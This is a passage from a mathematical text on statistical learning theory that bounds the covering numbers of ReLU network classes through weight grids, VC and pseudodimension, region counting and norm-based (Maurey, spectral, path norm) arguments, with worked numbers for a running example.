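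The network has at most V weights in total, so there are at most V^s ways to choose s positions. A grid with spacing ε/((L+1)V) has about 2(L+1)V/ε values. Each non-zero weight therefore multiplies the size of the cover by at most 2(L+1)V²/ε, and adding up the covers for every number of non-zero weights up to s gives

log N ≤ (s+1)·log(2(L+1)V²/ε).

The published proof used half this spacing, which would double the number of grid values and invalidate the count. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023) correct the spacing in *Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*, and the bound still holds.

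Suppose that only 570 of the 5,700 weights in the running example, or one in ten, may be non-zero. At radius 1/(80n) the entropy bound is about 28,600 nats, a seventh of the bound for the full class. The ratio is a seventh rather than a tenth because each non-zero weight now adds 50 nats instead of 36. The extra nats account for the weight's position, and they are an overestimate because the bound uses V, about 2.9 million, as the number of possible positions when there are only 5,700. With more than about 4,100 non-zero weights, the bound for the full class is smaller.

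The sparse bound is most useful for very wide networks. A network with s non-zero weights has at most s useful units in any layer, and we can delete the others without changing the function. Schmidt-Hieber uses this to replace the width in V by s, so the bound no longer depends on r. A class of sparse networks can then have far more potential weights than there are observations and still have a small entropy. But least squares now involves minimising over the positions of the non-zero weights as well as their values, which is harder.

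### Quantised weights

Computers store weights with a finite number of bits, so a network class on a real device is finite. In a class of quantised networks, all weights are multiples of some 2^(−b) within a fixed range. Such a class is an ε-cover of itself for every ε ≥ 0, so its entropy is at most the number of bits needed to store the weights.

If the weights in the running example are multiples of 2^(−31) in [−1, 1), for instance, each takes 32 bits and the entropy is at most 182,400 bits, or about 126,000 nats. The grid cover gives a smaller bound when ε is above roughly 0.013, which is the amplified spacing, 27 million times 2^(−31). In that range a coarser grid is enough, and the entropy bound grows with log(1/ε) as it does for real-valued weights. For all smaller ε, the bound stays at 126,000 nats.

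Ou and Bölcskei prove that the true entropy behaves the same way. If the weights are multiples of 2^(−b) between −2^(a+1) and 2^(a+1), the entropy is of order r²L times the smaller of a + b and log_2((r+1)^(L+1)·2^(a(L+1))/ε). The lower bound requires r and L to exceed some constant and (L+1)(a + b) to be at least a constant times log r.

With eight bits per weight, the entropy is at most 45,600 bits, or 31,600 nats, and the amplified spacing is about 210,000, so the entropy bound is the same at every radius that matters for responses in [−1, 1]. The more than sixfold drop in entropy reduces the estimation error bound by the same factor, but the approximation error may rise, because rounding a network's weights to eight bits can change its output completely.

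### Many weight settings for one function

The grid cover counts settings of the weights, and different settings can give the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output. A layer of r units has r! orderings, so the function computed by a typical network in F(L, r) comes from (r!)^L settings. An obvious objection to the grid cover is that it counts all of them.

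Shen (2023) removes them in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* by considering only networks in which the units of each hidden layer appear in decreasing order of their constants. These networks still produce every function in the class, but their weights fill only a fraction 1/(r!)^L of the original volume, and Shen's bound on the covering number falls by the same factor. The grid shows why, since rounding preserves the order of the constants, and r constants with G possible values each have about G^r/r! ordered arrangements when G is much larger than r².

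The factor is large, but it has little effect on error bounds because they depend on the logarithm of the covering number. In Shen's example of a single hidden layer of 128 units, the factor is 128!, or about 10^215, and its logarithm is only 496 nats. With ten inputs and the same radius of 1/(80n), the grid cover for that network has an entropy of about 45,800 nats, so the reduction is about 1%. In the running example, the reduction is 3·log(50!), or about 445 of 205,000 nats (0.2%). Reordering reduces the entropy by about r·log r per layer, while the entropy per layer is at least of order r²L·log r, so the relative reduction is even smaller in larger networks.

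ReLU networks have another symmetry, which Shen describes but leaves out of the bound because it depends on the activation function. We can multiply all the incoming weights of a hidden unit, including its constant, by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. This makes roughly one weight per hidden unit redundant. For the 150 hidden units of the running example, using this symmetry would lower the bound by at most about 5,400 nats, less than 3%.

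Shen acknowledges that the improved bounds still grow with the number of weights and can be vacuous for networks with far more weights than observations. There are other redundancies. For example, a unit's outgoing weights have no effect if its weighted sum is negative for every input. Listing redundancies one by one cannot show how much they could lower the bound in total. That requires a lower bound on the number of distinct functions.

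### A matching lower bound

Ou and Bölcskei prove such a bound. If the network has at least 60 units per layer and at least 60 layers, counting the output layer, and ε is below 1/2, then the entropy is at least a constant times

r²L·log((r+1)^L·B^L/ε),

which is the order of the upper bound. The result holds for every L_p distance over the cube [0, 1]^d, from p = 1 to the sup norm. Their proof constructs a large packing, in four steps.

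First, we need only consider functions of a single input, in L1 distance. A network can ignore all inputs but one, and L1 distance is the smallest of the L_p distances, so functions that are far apart in L1 are also far apart in the others.

Next, we divide [0, 1] into N equal cells and consider the continuous functions that are linear on each cell and at most E in absolute value. We can choose the values of such a function at the cell endpoints almost freely. Ou and Bölcskei show that this class contains a 2ε-packing whose size has logarithm at least N·log(E/(8εN)). For this lower bound to match the upper bound, the networks must be able to represent these functions with N of order r²L and log E of order L·log(rB).

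The number of cells comes from an earlier construction by Ou and Bölcskei. A network of width 20u and depth 30v with weights in [−1, 1] can produce every piecewise linear function with u²v breakpoints, provided the heights are very small. Such a network has roughly 12,000·u²v weights, so the number of breakpoints is proportional to the number of weights, at about one breakpoint per 12,000 weights.

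Finally, the remaining half of the layers make the heights large. A layer of width r with weights of size B can multiply its input by about Br/2, and 30v such layers raise the largest height E to the required order. This magnifies the differences between functions until they are more than 2ε apart. The same amplification magnifies rounding errors in the upper bound, which is why the grid there had to be so fine.

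The lower bound counts functions rather than weight settings, so it already accounts for every redundancy in the weights. For bounded weights, no other cover can improve the order of the entropy, and the second factor of L is unavoidable. Ou and Bölcskei conclude that a smaller architecture with bounded weights can reproduce every function of a larger one exactly only if its number of weights is of at least the same order. They also conclude that approximating every network in the class to accuracy κ < 1/8 with rounded weights takes at least a constant times log((r+1)^L·B^L/κ) bits per weight, which grows in proportion to the depth. An individual trained network may tolerate much coarser rounding.

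The constants in the upper and lower bounds are 30 and 1/92,160,000, which differ by a factor of 2.8 billion. For the smallest network that the theorem covers, with B = 1 and a radius of 1/(80n), the lower bound is less than one bit, while the grid cover for the same network with ten inputs gives about 83 million bits. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants for convenience and note that better ones are possible. The theorem does not cover the running example, which has three hidden layers, and the example's true entropy could be well below 205,000 nats.

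The theorem also concerns networks without truncation. Its construction does not apply to T_βF, because most functions in the packing take values far outside [−β, β] and truncation would flatten them. Another result in the same paper gives a lower bound for truncated networks. For r and L above some constant, networks with weights in [−1, 1] can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] to within an error of order 1/(r²L²·log r), and truncation at β = 1 cannot make the approximation worse. A cover of the truncated networks at this radius is therefore also a cover of the Lipschitz functions at twice the radius. The entropy of the Lipschitz functions is of order 1/ε, so that of the truncated networks is at least of order r²L²·log r. The grid cover gives an upper bound of the same order at that radius, so the entropy of truncated networks there also grows with the square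 of the depth.

The rounding argument requires a bound B on the weights. The grid needs more values as B grows, and without a bound the untruncated networks have infinite covering numbers. Covering truncated networks with unbounded weights requires a different argument, based on counting sign patterns on the sample points instead of weight settings.

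## Covering a network class by counting sign patterns

A truncated class can have small covers even when its weights are unbounded. One example is the class of functions min(1, wx) on [0, 1], which a ReLU unit with output weight w computes when its output is truncated at 1. We can bound the size of such covers by counting the patterns that a class's functions can produce on finitely many points.

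### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class of sets shatters n points if every one of the 2^n subsets of the points is the part that lies inside some set in the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class shatters. Kohler gives several examples:

- Half-lines (−∞, a] shatter any single point. They cannot shatter two points, because no half-line contains only the larger one. The VC dimension is 1.
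- Intervals (a, b] shatter any two points but no three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is 2.
- Half-planes shatter three points that do not lie on a line, and their VC dimension is 3.
- Convex sets in the plane shatter any number of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite.

Linear algebra shows why half-planes cannot shatter four points. A half-plane is the set where some function g(x) = a + b·x is at least zero, and these functions form a vector space of dimension 3. Their values at four points therefore fill a subspace of dimension at most 3, so there are numbers γ_1, ..., γ_4, at least one of them negative, with Σ γ_i·g(x_i) = 0 for every g. If a half-plane contained exactly the points with γ_i ≥ 0, every term of this sum would be at least zero and one or more would be positive, so the sum could not be zero.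 The same argument shows that if the functions g form a vector space of dimension q, the sets where g(x) ≥ 0 have VC dimension at most q.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class with VC dimension V picks out at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, V) ≤ (en/V)^V

different subsets of n ≥ V points, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n points. Intervals attain the first bound. On ten points they pick out 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 subsets. For any class, then, the number of subsets is either 2^n for every n or at most a polynomial in n.

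The proof uses the fact that the class shatters no group of V + 1 of the n points, so each such group has a missing pattern, meaning a subset the class doesn't pick out. If the missing pattern were always the whole group, the class could pick out only subsets with at most V points, and the sum counts exactly those subsets. Kohler reduces the general case to this one by adding the points one at a time to the missing patterns of the groups that contain them and showing that the number of subsets still allowed never falls.

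### Pseudodimension

For real-valued functions, we give each point x_i a threshold t_i and record whether f(x_i) lies above or below it. The pseudodimension is the largest number of points for which some choice of thresholds lets the class produce every pattern. Equivalently, it is the VC dimension of the sets under the graphs of the functions. From here on, V denotes the pseudodimension.

The functions min(1, wx) have V = 1. They never decrease as w grows, so two points cannot have both the pattern (above, below) and the pattern (below, above). Each pattern would need a larger w than the other.

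Truncation cannot raise V. All truncated functions lie on the same side of a threshold that is above β or at most −β, so such a threshold cannot be part of a shattered set. At any other threshold, f and T_βf lie on the same side, so any set shattered by the truncated functions is also shattered by the original ones.

For neural networks, the pseudodimension is also the VC dimension of a slightly larger network. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) explains that adding one input, for the threshold t, and one weight is enough. The larger network computes f(x) − t, which is positive exactly when f(x) is above t.

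### From the pseudodimension to covers

Let a class take values in [−β, β] and have pseudodimension V ≥ 2. For every ε < β/2, Kohler proves that

N_1(ε) ≤ 3·((4eβ/ε)·log(6eβ/ε))^V

on any sample of any size, and also in L1 distance for any probability distribution. The entropy is thus at most about V·log(1/ε), as in a parametric class with V parameters.

To prove the bound, suppose m functions are pairwise more than ε apart in L1 distance, and draw k random points (x, t) with x from the given distribution and t uniform on [−β, β]. For any two of these functions, a random point falls between their graphs with probability at least ε/(2β), so all k points miss the gap with probability at most exp(−kε/(2β)). If k is about (2β/ε)·log(2m), then on average at least a third of the m functions differ from all the others in which points lie under their graphs. This gives at least m/3 distinct subsets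 of the k points. By Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem, there are at most (ek/V)^V such subsets. Since k grows only like log m, solving m/3 ≤ (ek/V)^V for m gives the bound.

A fixed grid of thresholds gives a version in max distance. At each of n sample points, we place thresholds 2ε apart between −β and β, which makes about nβ/ε point-threshold pairs. Functions with the same sign pattern on all pairs fall into the same interval of length 2ε at every sample point, so N_max(ε) ≤ (enβ/(εV))^V for n ≥ V. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) applies a bound of this type to truncated ReLU networks.

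### Fat-shattering and L2 covers

The pseudodimension does not depend on scale. The 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] have finite covering numbers, but their pseudodimension is infinite because tiny wiggles around the constant 1/2 produce every pattern of values above and below 1/2 at any number of points.

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest number of points with thresholds t_i such that, for every pattern, some function is at least t_i + γ at the points marked "above" and at most t_i at the others. For the 1-Lipschitz functions, two neighbouring shattered points must be at least γ apart, so the dimension at scale γ is at most 1 + 1/γ. According to *Entropy, dimension and the Elton-Pajor Theorem*, sample averages converge to expectations uniformly over a bounded class, for every distribution, exactly when this dimension is finite at every scale.

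Mendelson and Vershynin, in *Entropy and the Combinatorial Dimension*, proved that for functions with values in [−1, 1] and every probability distribution,

N_2(ε) ≤ (2/ε)^(K·fat(cε)) for 0 < ε < 1,

where fat(cε) is the fat-shattering dimension at scale cε, and K and c are absolute constants. Dudley had proved this for functions with values 0 and 1 in 1978, and Talagrand had proved a version with a higher power of the logarithm in 1992. For the Lipschitz functions, the theorem gives an entropy of order (1/ε)·log(1/ε), one logarithm above the true order.

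A large L2 covering number means that a class contains many functions that are far apart. By the theorem, such a class must also produce every pattern, with a gap, on some large set of points. Conversely, for some distribution the entropy is at least a constant times the fat-shattering dimension.

The fat-shattering dimension is at most the pseudodimension V, so the L2 entropy is at most K·V·log(2/ε). Both ways of bounding the covering number therefore require a bound on V for networks.

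### Counting regions in weight space

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that ReLU networks satisfy

V ≤ c·L·W·log W

for a constant c, however large the weights. Their proof fixes the inputs and treats the output as a function of the weights.

Consider a network with one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = v·σ(wx). At x = 1 the output is vw if w > 0 and 0 otherwise, so it is a polynomial in v and w on each side of the line w = 0, but not on the whole plane. In a larger network, more conditions of this kind divide the weight space into regions, and the proof counts the regions.

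The count relies on a bound for polynomials that goes back to Warren in 1968. If p polynomials in q ≤ p variables have degree at most D, their signs form at most

2·(2epD/q)^q

different patterns. With one variable, the reason is easy to see. The polynomials have at most pD zeros in total, which cut the line into at most pD + 1 intervals, and no sign changes within an interval. With more variables, the proof bounds the number of connected pieces that remain when the zeros are removed.

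We fix m inputs and their thresholds. The input to each unit in the first hidden layer is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. We divide the weight space into regions where the signs of these unit inputs at all m points are constant. Within one region, each unit's output at each point is either always zero or always equal to its input. The inputs to the second layer are sums of these outputs multiplied by second-layer weights, so they are polynomials of degree 2. Their signs divide each region into smaller ones, and the inputs to the third layer have degree 3 there. After the last hidden layer, the network's output at each point is a polynomial of degree L + 1 on each region, and Warren's bound limits the number of sign patterns of the outputs minus their thresholds.

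Let k_l be the number of units in layer l and W_l the number of weights in layers 1 to l, with the output as layer L + 1. The total number of patterns is at most the product over all layers of

2·(2e·m·k_l·l/W_l)^(W_l).

The table gives each layer's factor for the running example with m = 200,000 points.

| Layer | Units | Weights up to this layer | Degree | Factor at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
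| 1 | 50 | 550 | 1 | 2^9,100 |
| 2 | 50 | 3,100 | 2 | 2^46,800 |
| 3 | 50 | 5,650 | 3 | 2^83,700 |
| Output | 1 | 5,700 | 4 | 2^54,600 |

The product, which bounds the number of sign patterns, is about 2^194,200. Shattering 200,000 points would take 2^200,000 patterns, so V is below 200,000. In general, the exponents W_l add up to at most (L+1)·W, and each base is at most 2em(L+1). If the network class shatters m points, then 2^m is at most the product, and solving for m gives a bound on V of order L·W·log W.

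Depth affects the bound in two ways. Each layer refines the partition, and because its polynomials also involve the weights of all earlier layers, the exponents add up to a multiple of W. Each layer also raises the degree by one, but the degree appears in the base, so it affects only the logarithm. In the running example, the exponents add up to 15,000, or 2.6 times W, a ratio that Bartlett and colleagues call the effective depth. Weights near the input contribute most to it, because a first-layer weight is counted in all four exponents and an output weight in only one.

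Results for other activation functions support this account. If a unit outputs only 0 or 1, its output is constant within a region, so the inputs to the next layer's units depend only on that layer's weights. The exponents then add up to W, and the VC dimension is of order W·log W at any depth. If the activation is piecewise quadratic, the polynomial degree roughly doubles with every layer and its logarithm grows in proportion to L, so the upper bound contains a term of order W·L². *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems* (2026) extends the method to derivatives of networks with the activation max{z, 0}², which matter when a network is used to solve a differential equation.

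### How close the bound is

Bartlett and colleagues also construct ReLU networks with at most W weights and L layers whose VC dimension is at least

W·L·log(W/L)/C

for a constant C, provided that L and W/L are large enough. The construction stores labels in the digits of the weights. To label n groups of s points arbitrarily, it writes the s labels of each group as the binary digits of one weight. The first layer selects the weight for the group, and later layers extract its digits and output the one for the given point.

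Such a network with 5,700 weights and 53 layers can shatter 53,780 points by extracting one digit at a time. By extracting two digits at a time, it can shatter almost as many, 53,680, with only 28 layers. Extracting several digits at once adds the logarithmic factor to an earlier lower bound of order W·L.

The upper and lower bounds have the same order unless the depth is almost as large as the number of weights. Bartlett and colleagues show that digit extraction cannot do better than this, and *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) still relies on the same bounds. The lower bound is for specially designed networks with many inputs and most of their weights near the input, so a fully connected network with ten inputs, like the running example, could have a smaller V.

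### The entropy of truncated networks

For d ≤ r, the number of weights W is of order L·r², so V is of order L²r²·log(Lr). Combined with the cover bounds, this gives truncated ReLU networks with arbitrary weights an entropy of order

L²r²·log(Lr)·log(1/ε).

In *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, Kohler and Langer (2020) derive the L1 version for a radius that shrinks like a power of 1/n, so log(1/ε) is of order log n. Ou and Bölcskei prove the L2 version for any distribution of the inputs, using Mendelson and Vershynin's theorem.

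For weights in [−B, B], rounding gives an entropy of order r²L²·log(rB) + r²L·log(1/ε). The two bounds compare as follows.

| | Rounding | Sign patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | in [−B, B] | any |
| Distance | sup norm | L1 or L2, any distribution |
| Term without ε | r²L²·log(rB) | none |
| Factor on log(1/ε) | r²L | r²L²·log(Lr) |
| Effect of B | adds r²L²·log B | none |

At a fixed radius and fixed B, both bounds grow roughly like r²L². As the radius shrinks, the sign-pattern bound grows faster by a factor of L·log(Lr).

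Removing the bound on the weights improves approximation only a little. Ou and Bölcskei compare entropies, as in the lower bound for truncated networks, to show that the largest L2 error over all 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] is at least of order 1/(r²L²·(log(rL))²), even with unbounded weights. Networks with weights in [−1, 1] already achieve an error of order 1/(r²L²·log r).

### The running example

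The constant c in the bound on V is usually left unspecified. With c = 1, the running example has

V = 3·5,700·log 5,700 ≈ 148,000.

This is a reference value, not a proven bound. The direct count above gives 200,000, and the general formula of Bartlett and colleagues, with its explicit constants, gives 227,000.

At the radius 1/(80n) in Kohler's oracle inequality, the base of the L1 cover bound is about 1.8·10^10. Its logarithm is 23.6, so the entropy is about 148,000 · 23.6, or 3.5 million nats. With V = 200,000 it would be 4.7 million nats. Rounding gave 205,000 nats, 17 times less than the 3.5 million.

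Part of the reason is that V does not depend on the size of the weights. Dividing all weights by a large number λ, and the constants in layer l by λ^l, divides the network's output by λ^(L+1). If we divide the thresholds by the same factor, every pattern stays the same. Networks with weights in [−1, 1] therefore have the same V as networks with arbitrary weights, so bounding the weights cannot improve the estimate. A bound does reduce the entropy from rounding, but that entropy grows so slowly with B that it would reach 3.5 million nats only at B of about 10^62.

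Most of the excess, however, comes from using V as an intermediate step. The cover bound adds 23.6 nats for each of the 148,000 dimensions, as if the network could adjust its values at that many points independently and to full accuracy. Many of these dimensions come from switching units on and off, which changes the sign pattern but adds nothing to the network's 5,700 free parameters.

Counting regions directly at the n sample points avoids this. We divide the weight space according to the signs of the inputs to all hidden units, as before, and compare the output at each point with the grid of thresholds from the max-distance bound. The number of patterns then bounds N_max(ε), and the grid affects only the factor for the output layer.

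For the running example at radius 1/(80n), the hidden layers contribute 111,800 nats and the output layer 150,700, for a total of 262,500. This is only 28% more than the rounding figure, and it requires no bound on the weights. For L ≤ n, the entropy is of order r²L²·log n + r²L·log(1/ε), so the accuracy term is now added to the depth term instead of multiplying it.

Unlike this bound, the bound through V does not grow with the number of sample points n. It therefore also works for L1 and L2 distances over a distribution, and at any fixed radius it is the smaller of the two once n is large enough.

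### Other activation functions

The region count requires an activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Without that condition, even a class with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. For example, the functions sin(ax), with parameter a, produce every sign pattern on arbitrarily large finite sets.

For sigmoid and tanh units, no division of the weight space makes the output a polynomial. But the derivative of the sigmoid function s is s(1 − s), a polynomial in s. Functions built from such relations are called Pfaffian, and Khovanskii's theory bounds the number of connected pieces in their zero sets. This bound replaces the polynomial count.

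The resulting bounds are much larger. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) quotes an upper bound of order W²k² for a sigmoid network with k units. With the constant set to 1, this bound is about 7·10^11 for the running example's architecture, five million times the figure for ReLU units. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) attributes the gap to the limits of current mathematics, which make tight bounds hard to prove for these functions. It is therefore unclear whether sigmoid networks have much larger VC dimensions.

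For smooth activations, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) instead covers the set of weight vectors and uses that cover to construct one for the network class. This again requires bounded weights.

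## Covers that depend on the size of the weights, not their number

The grid cover and the count of sign patterns both give entropy bounds that grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. Adding a thousand units to a layer therefore raises the bound, even if their weights are so close to zero that the output hardly changes. Norm-based covers avoid this by limiting the norm of each layer's weight matrix without limiting the number of units.

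### Sparse random averages

The main tool is an argument by Bernard Maurey that Gilles Pisier published in 1980. Take a linear function f(x) = w·x of d inputs in [−1, 1], with |w_1| + ... + |w_d| ≤ a. It is a weighted average of the 2d functions a·x_j and −a·x_j. (If the |w_j| add up to less than a, the remaining weight is split equally between a·x_1 and −a·x_1, which cancel.) Draw k of these functions at random, with the weights of the average as probabilities, and take the plain average of the draws.

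At each sample point this random average has mean f(x_i) and variance at most a²/k. Its expected squared L2 distance from f on the sample is therefore at most a²/k, so at least one outcome of the draws lies within a/√k of f. There are at most (2d)^k outcomes, and together they cover the class. With k equal to a²/ε² rounded up, the entropy at radius ε is at most

k·log(2d).

For a = 1 and ε = 0.1, Maurey's bound on the entropy is 300 nats with ten inputs and 1,450 nats with a million. The volume argument gives d·log(3/ε), which is 34 nats with ten inputs and 3.4 million with a million. Maurey's cover is worse for small problems but far better for large ones, because its entropy grows only logarithmically with the number of weights. As ε shrinks, however, its entropy grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

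Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky apply the argument to a whole layer at once in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. A layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix with one row per unit. Let b be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows, and let ρ be the root mean square length of the layer's input vectors over the sample. The building blocks are now matrices that pass a single input to a single unit, and a layer with r inputs and r units has 2r² of them, counting signs. If every input is rescaled to the same average size, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the weights on the blocks by bρ. The set of outputs that the layer can produce on the sample therefore has entropy at most about (b²ρ²/ε²)·log(2r²).

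### Passing the cover through the layers

A network with L hidden layers has L + 1 weight matrices, counting the output weights. Let s_i bound the spectral norm of the i-th matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and let b_i bound the sum of the Euclidean norms of its rows. From here on, ρ refers to the inputs of the whole network.

We build the cover one layer at a time, starting at the input. For each member of the cover of the first layer's outputs, we cover the outputs that the second layer can compute from it, and we continue this way to the last layer. The sizes of these covers multiply, so their entropies add.

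An error ε_i made in layer i grows by a factor of at most s_(i+1)···s_(L+1) on its way to the output, because ReLU units never enlarge a difference. The vectors that enter layer i have root mean square length at most ρ·s_1···s_(i−1). If layer i may use a share α_i of the total radius ε, its entropy is at most

(ρ²·log(2r²)/ε²)·(s_1···s_(L+1))²·(b_i/s_i)²/α_i².

The shares that minimise the sum over all layers are proportional to (b_i/s_i)^(2/3), and they give

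log N_2(ε) ≤ (ρ²·log(2r²)/ε²)·(s_1···s_(L+1))²·(Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))³.

The formula assumes d ≤ r and units without constant terms, although a network can reproduce them with an extra input fixed at 1. It also holds if b_i measures the distance of the matrix from a reference matrix that does not depend on the data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky suggest the identity matrix as the reference for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input.

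### How width returns

The width r appears explicitly only in the logarithm, but the ratios b_i/s_i can also grow with r. The ratio is 1 if only one unit in the layer has non-zero weights, and r if the matrix is orthogonal, meaning its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. With orthogonal matrices in every hidden layer, the entropy is of order L³r²·log r/ε², which is no better than the bound from counting weights.

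In the running example, suppose that the two 50-by-50 matrices are orthogonal, that the first-layer matrix has ten perpendicular columns of length 1 and rows of equal length, and that the output weights have Euclidean length 1. All spectral norms are then 1. For inputs spread uniformly over the cube, ρ² is 10/3, and the norm-based entropy bound at ε = 0.1 is 133 million nats, compared with about 115,000 for the grid cover. If we hold all the s_i and b_i fixed and add units, the grid cover's entropy grows like r² while the norm-based bound grows like log r, so the norm-based bound becomes smaller at about 1,900 units per layer.

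Some dependence on width is unavoidable if we control only the spectral norms. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir prove in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) that the Rademacher complexity of such a class can grow like √r.

### How depth returns

Write the entropy bound as R²/ε². For functions with values in [−1, 1], Dudley's integral with the cutoff α = 1/√n bounds the Rademacher complexity by

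4/√n + (12R/√n)·log(√n/2).

The bound is of order R·log n/√n, so the sample size needed for a fixed accuracy grows like R², up to logarithmic factors. One factor of R² is the square of the product of all the spectral norms. Another is the cubed sum, which is at least (L+1)³ because b_i is never smaller than the corresponding spectral norm. The table gives the smallest possible product of these two factors when every layer has the same spectral norm.

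| Hidden layers | Norm 1 | Norm 1.5 | Norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 1,640 | 16,384 |
| 6 | 343 | 100,000 | 5.6 million |
| 10 | 1,331 | 10 million | 5.6 billion |
| 30 | 29,791 | 2.5·10^15 | 1.4·10^23 |

Going from three hidden layers to six multiplies the required sample size by 343 if each norm is 2, but only by about five if each norm is 1. The norms can also be slightly larger than 1. If each is at most 1 + 1/(L+1), their product stays below e, about 2.72, at any depth.

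Any bound that depends on the weights only through these norms must contain the product. A ReLU network can imitate a linear function by passing one number through all its layers, and layer i can multiply it by s_i. The class therefore contains nearly linear functions whose weight vectors have length s_1···s_(L+1). Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use this to show that the Rademacher complexity is at least of order ρ·s_1···s_(L+1)/√n. Their lower bound does not contain the cubed sum, so the factor (L+1)³ may come from the proof of the upper bound.

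### Removing the extra depth factors

An earlier bound by Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) uses Frobenius norms, where the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If M is the product of these norms over all layers and every input has length at most ρ, their bound on the generalisation error is of order

ρ·2^(L+1)·M/√n.

The bound does not depend on width, but it doubles with every layer even if all the norms are 1. The proof removes the layers one at a time, and the ReLU function introduces a factor of 2 each time.

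Golowich and colleagues found a way to keep these factors inside a logarithm. As in the proof of Massart's lemma, the expected supremum of a signed sum is at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the expected supremum of exp(λ · signed sum), for any λ > 0. Removing the layers inside the exponential still produces the factor 2^(L+1), but its logarithm is only (L+1)·log 2. What remains after the last layer is the length of the vector Σ U_i x_i, which has mean at most ρ√n and light tails. The n-fold Rademacher complexity is then at most

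(L+1)·log 2/λ + Mρ√n + λM²ρ²n/2.

The best λ gives a Rademacher complexity of at most

ρ·M·(1 + √(2·log 2·(L+1)))/√n.

With 30 hidden layers the factor in parentheses is 7.6, whereas 2^31 is about two billion.

The same paper removes the explicit depth factor under the further assumption that the product of the layers' spectral norms is at least Γ. A layer's Frobenius norm is at least its spectral norm, and the two are equal only for a matrix of rank one. So if the product of the Frobenius norms is at most M, a very deep network must contain a layer of almost rank one. That layer passes on little more than a single number, so the layers after it act almost as a function of one variable, which has small complexity at any depth. Up to other logarithmic factors, the bound replaces √((L+1)/n) with √(log(M/Γ))/n^(1/4). With a million observations and log(M/Γ) of about 1, the new bound is smaller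 only for networks with more than about a thousand layers. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) improves the result with a bound that has no depth factor unless the two norms nearly agree in almost all of the early layers.

All these bounds keep the product M, so they again include a factor of 2^(L+1) when every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the others. It builds on a result for a class of linear predictors with weight norm a. For that class, one sample size works in every dimension, but it is exponential in a²/ε², where ε is the accuracy. With a = 1, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, that is 2^100 observations.

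### Path norms

In *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks*, Barron and Klusowski (2018) measure the whole network with a single quantity, the path norm. A path runs from an input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. The path norm is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding up the products.

Their cover applies Maurey's idea to paths. They draw k paths at random, with probabilities proportional to these products, and build a new network whose weights come from how often each connection occurs among the draws. The new network has at most k(L+1) non-zero weights, and some outcome lies within (L+1)·V/√k of the original in L2 distance. Here V is a version of the path norm that also takes account of parts of the network. The entropy of the class is then of order

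L³V²·log r/ε².

The theorem assumes inputs in [−1, 1]. It also assumes ReLU units, because the proof uses σ(cz) = c·σ(z) for c ≥ 0. *Total Path Variation for Deep Nets with General Activation Functions* (2019) extends the approach to other Lipschitz activations that are zero at zero. It also points out that the path norm is a norm of a product of matrices, which can be exponentially smaller than a product of norms. For example, suppose every hidden layer has two units and swaps their values, multiplying one by 4 and the other by 1/4. Two such layers return the original values. Over ten layers, the products of weights along the paths add up to 2, while the product of the spectral norms is 4^10, about a million.

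In other cases the path norm is larger. The table compares four 64-by-64 matrices, all with spectral norm 1. The largest row sum is the largest total of absolute weights entering any one unit.

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Sum of row lengths | Largest row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| Entries ±1/8 with perpendicular rows | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| All entries 1/64 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| A single 1, all other entries 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

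Ten identity layers of width 64 multiply the product of Frobenius norms by 8^10, about a billion, but leave the path norm unchanged. Ten layers whose weights form an orthogonal matrix with entries ±1/8 multiply both by about a billion, although such a matrix never changes the length of a vector. A small path norm therefore requires each unit's absolute incoming weights to add up to about 1. A small product of Frobenius norms requires nearly all of each layer's activity to lie in a few directions.

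An entropy of order 1/ε² also limits the rate, because Yang and Barron's equation κ² = log M(κ)/n then gives a κ² of order n^(−1/2). The techniques that reduce the error to order 1/n for parametric classes therefore do not help. Solving the equation for the path-norm class gives an L2 error of order V·√(L³·log r/n). Barron and Klusowski prove lower bounds that show this is close to the best possible.

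### Depth in variation spaces

In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), Nakhleh and Nowak define a space of functions that contains networks of any width. They start from linear functions with bounded coefficients. At each further layer, they apply the activation function to every function built so far and allow all linear combinations whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 1, along with the limits of such combinations. For ReLU units, the resulting norm is never larger than the path norm.

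After L hidden layers, the functions of norm at most 1 have L2 entropy of order

(L + log d)/ε²

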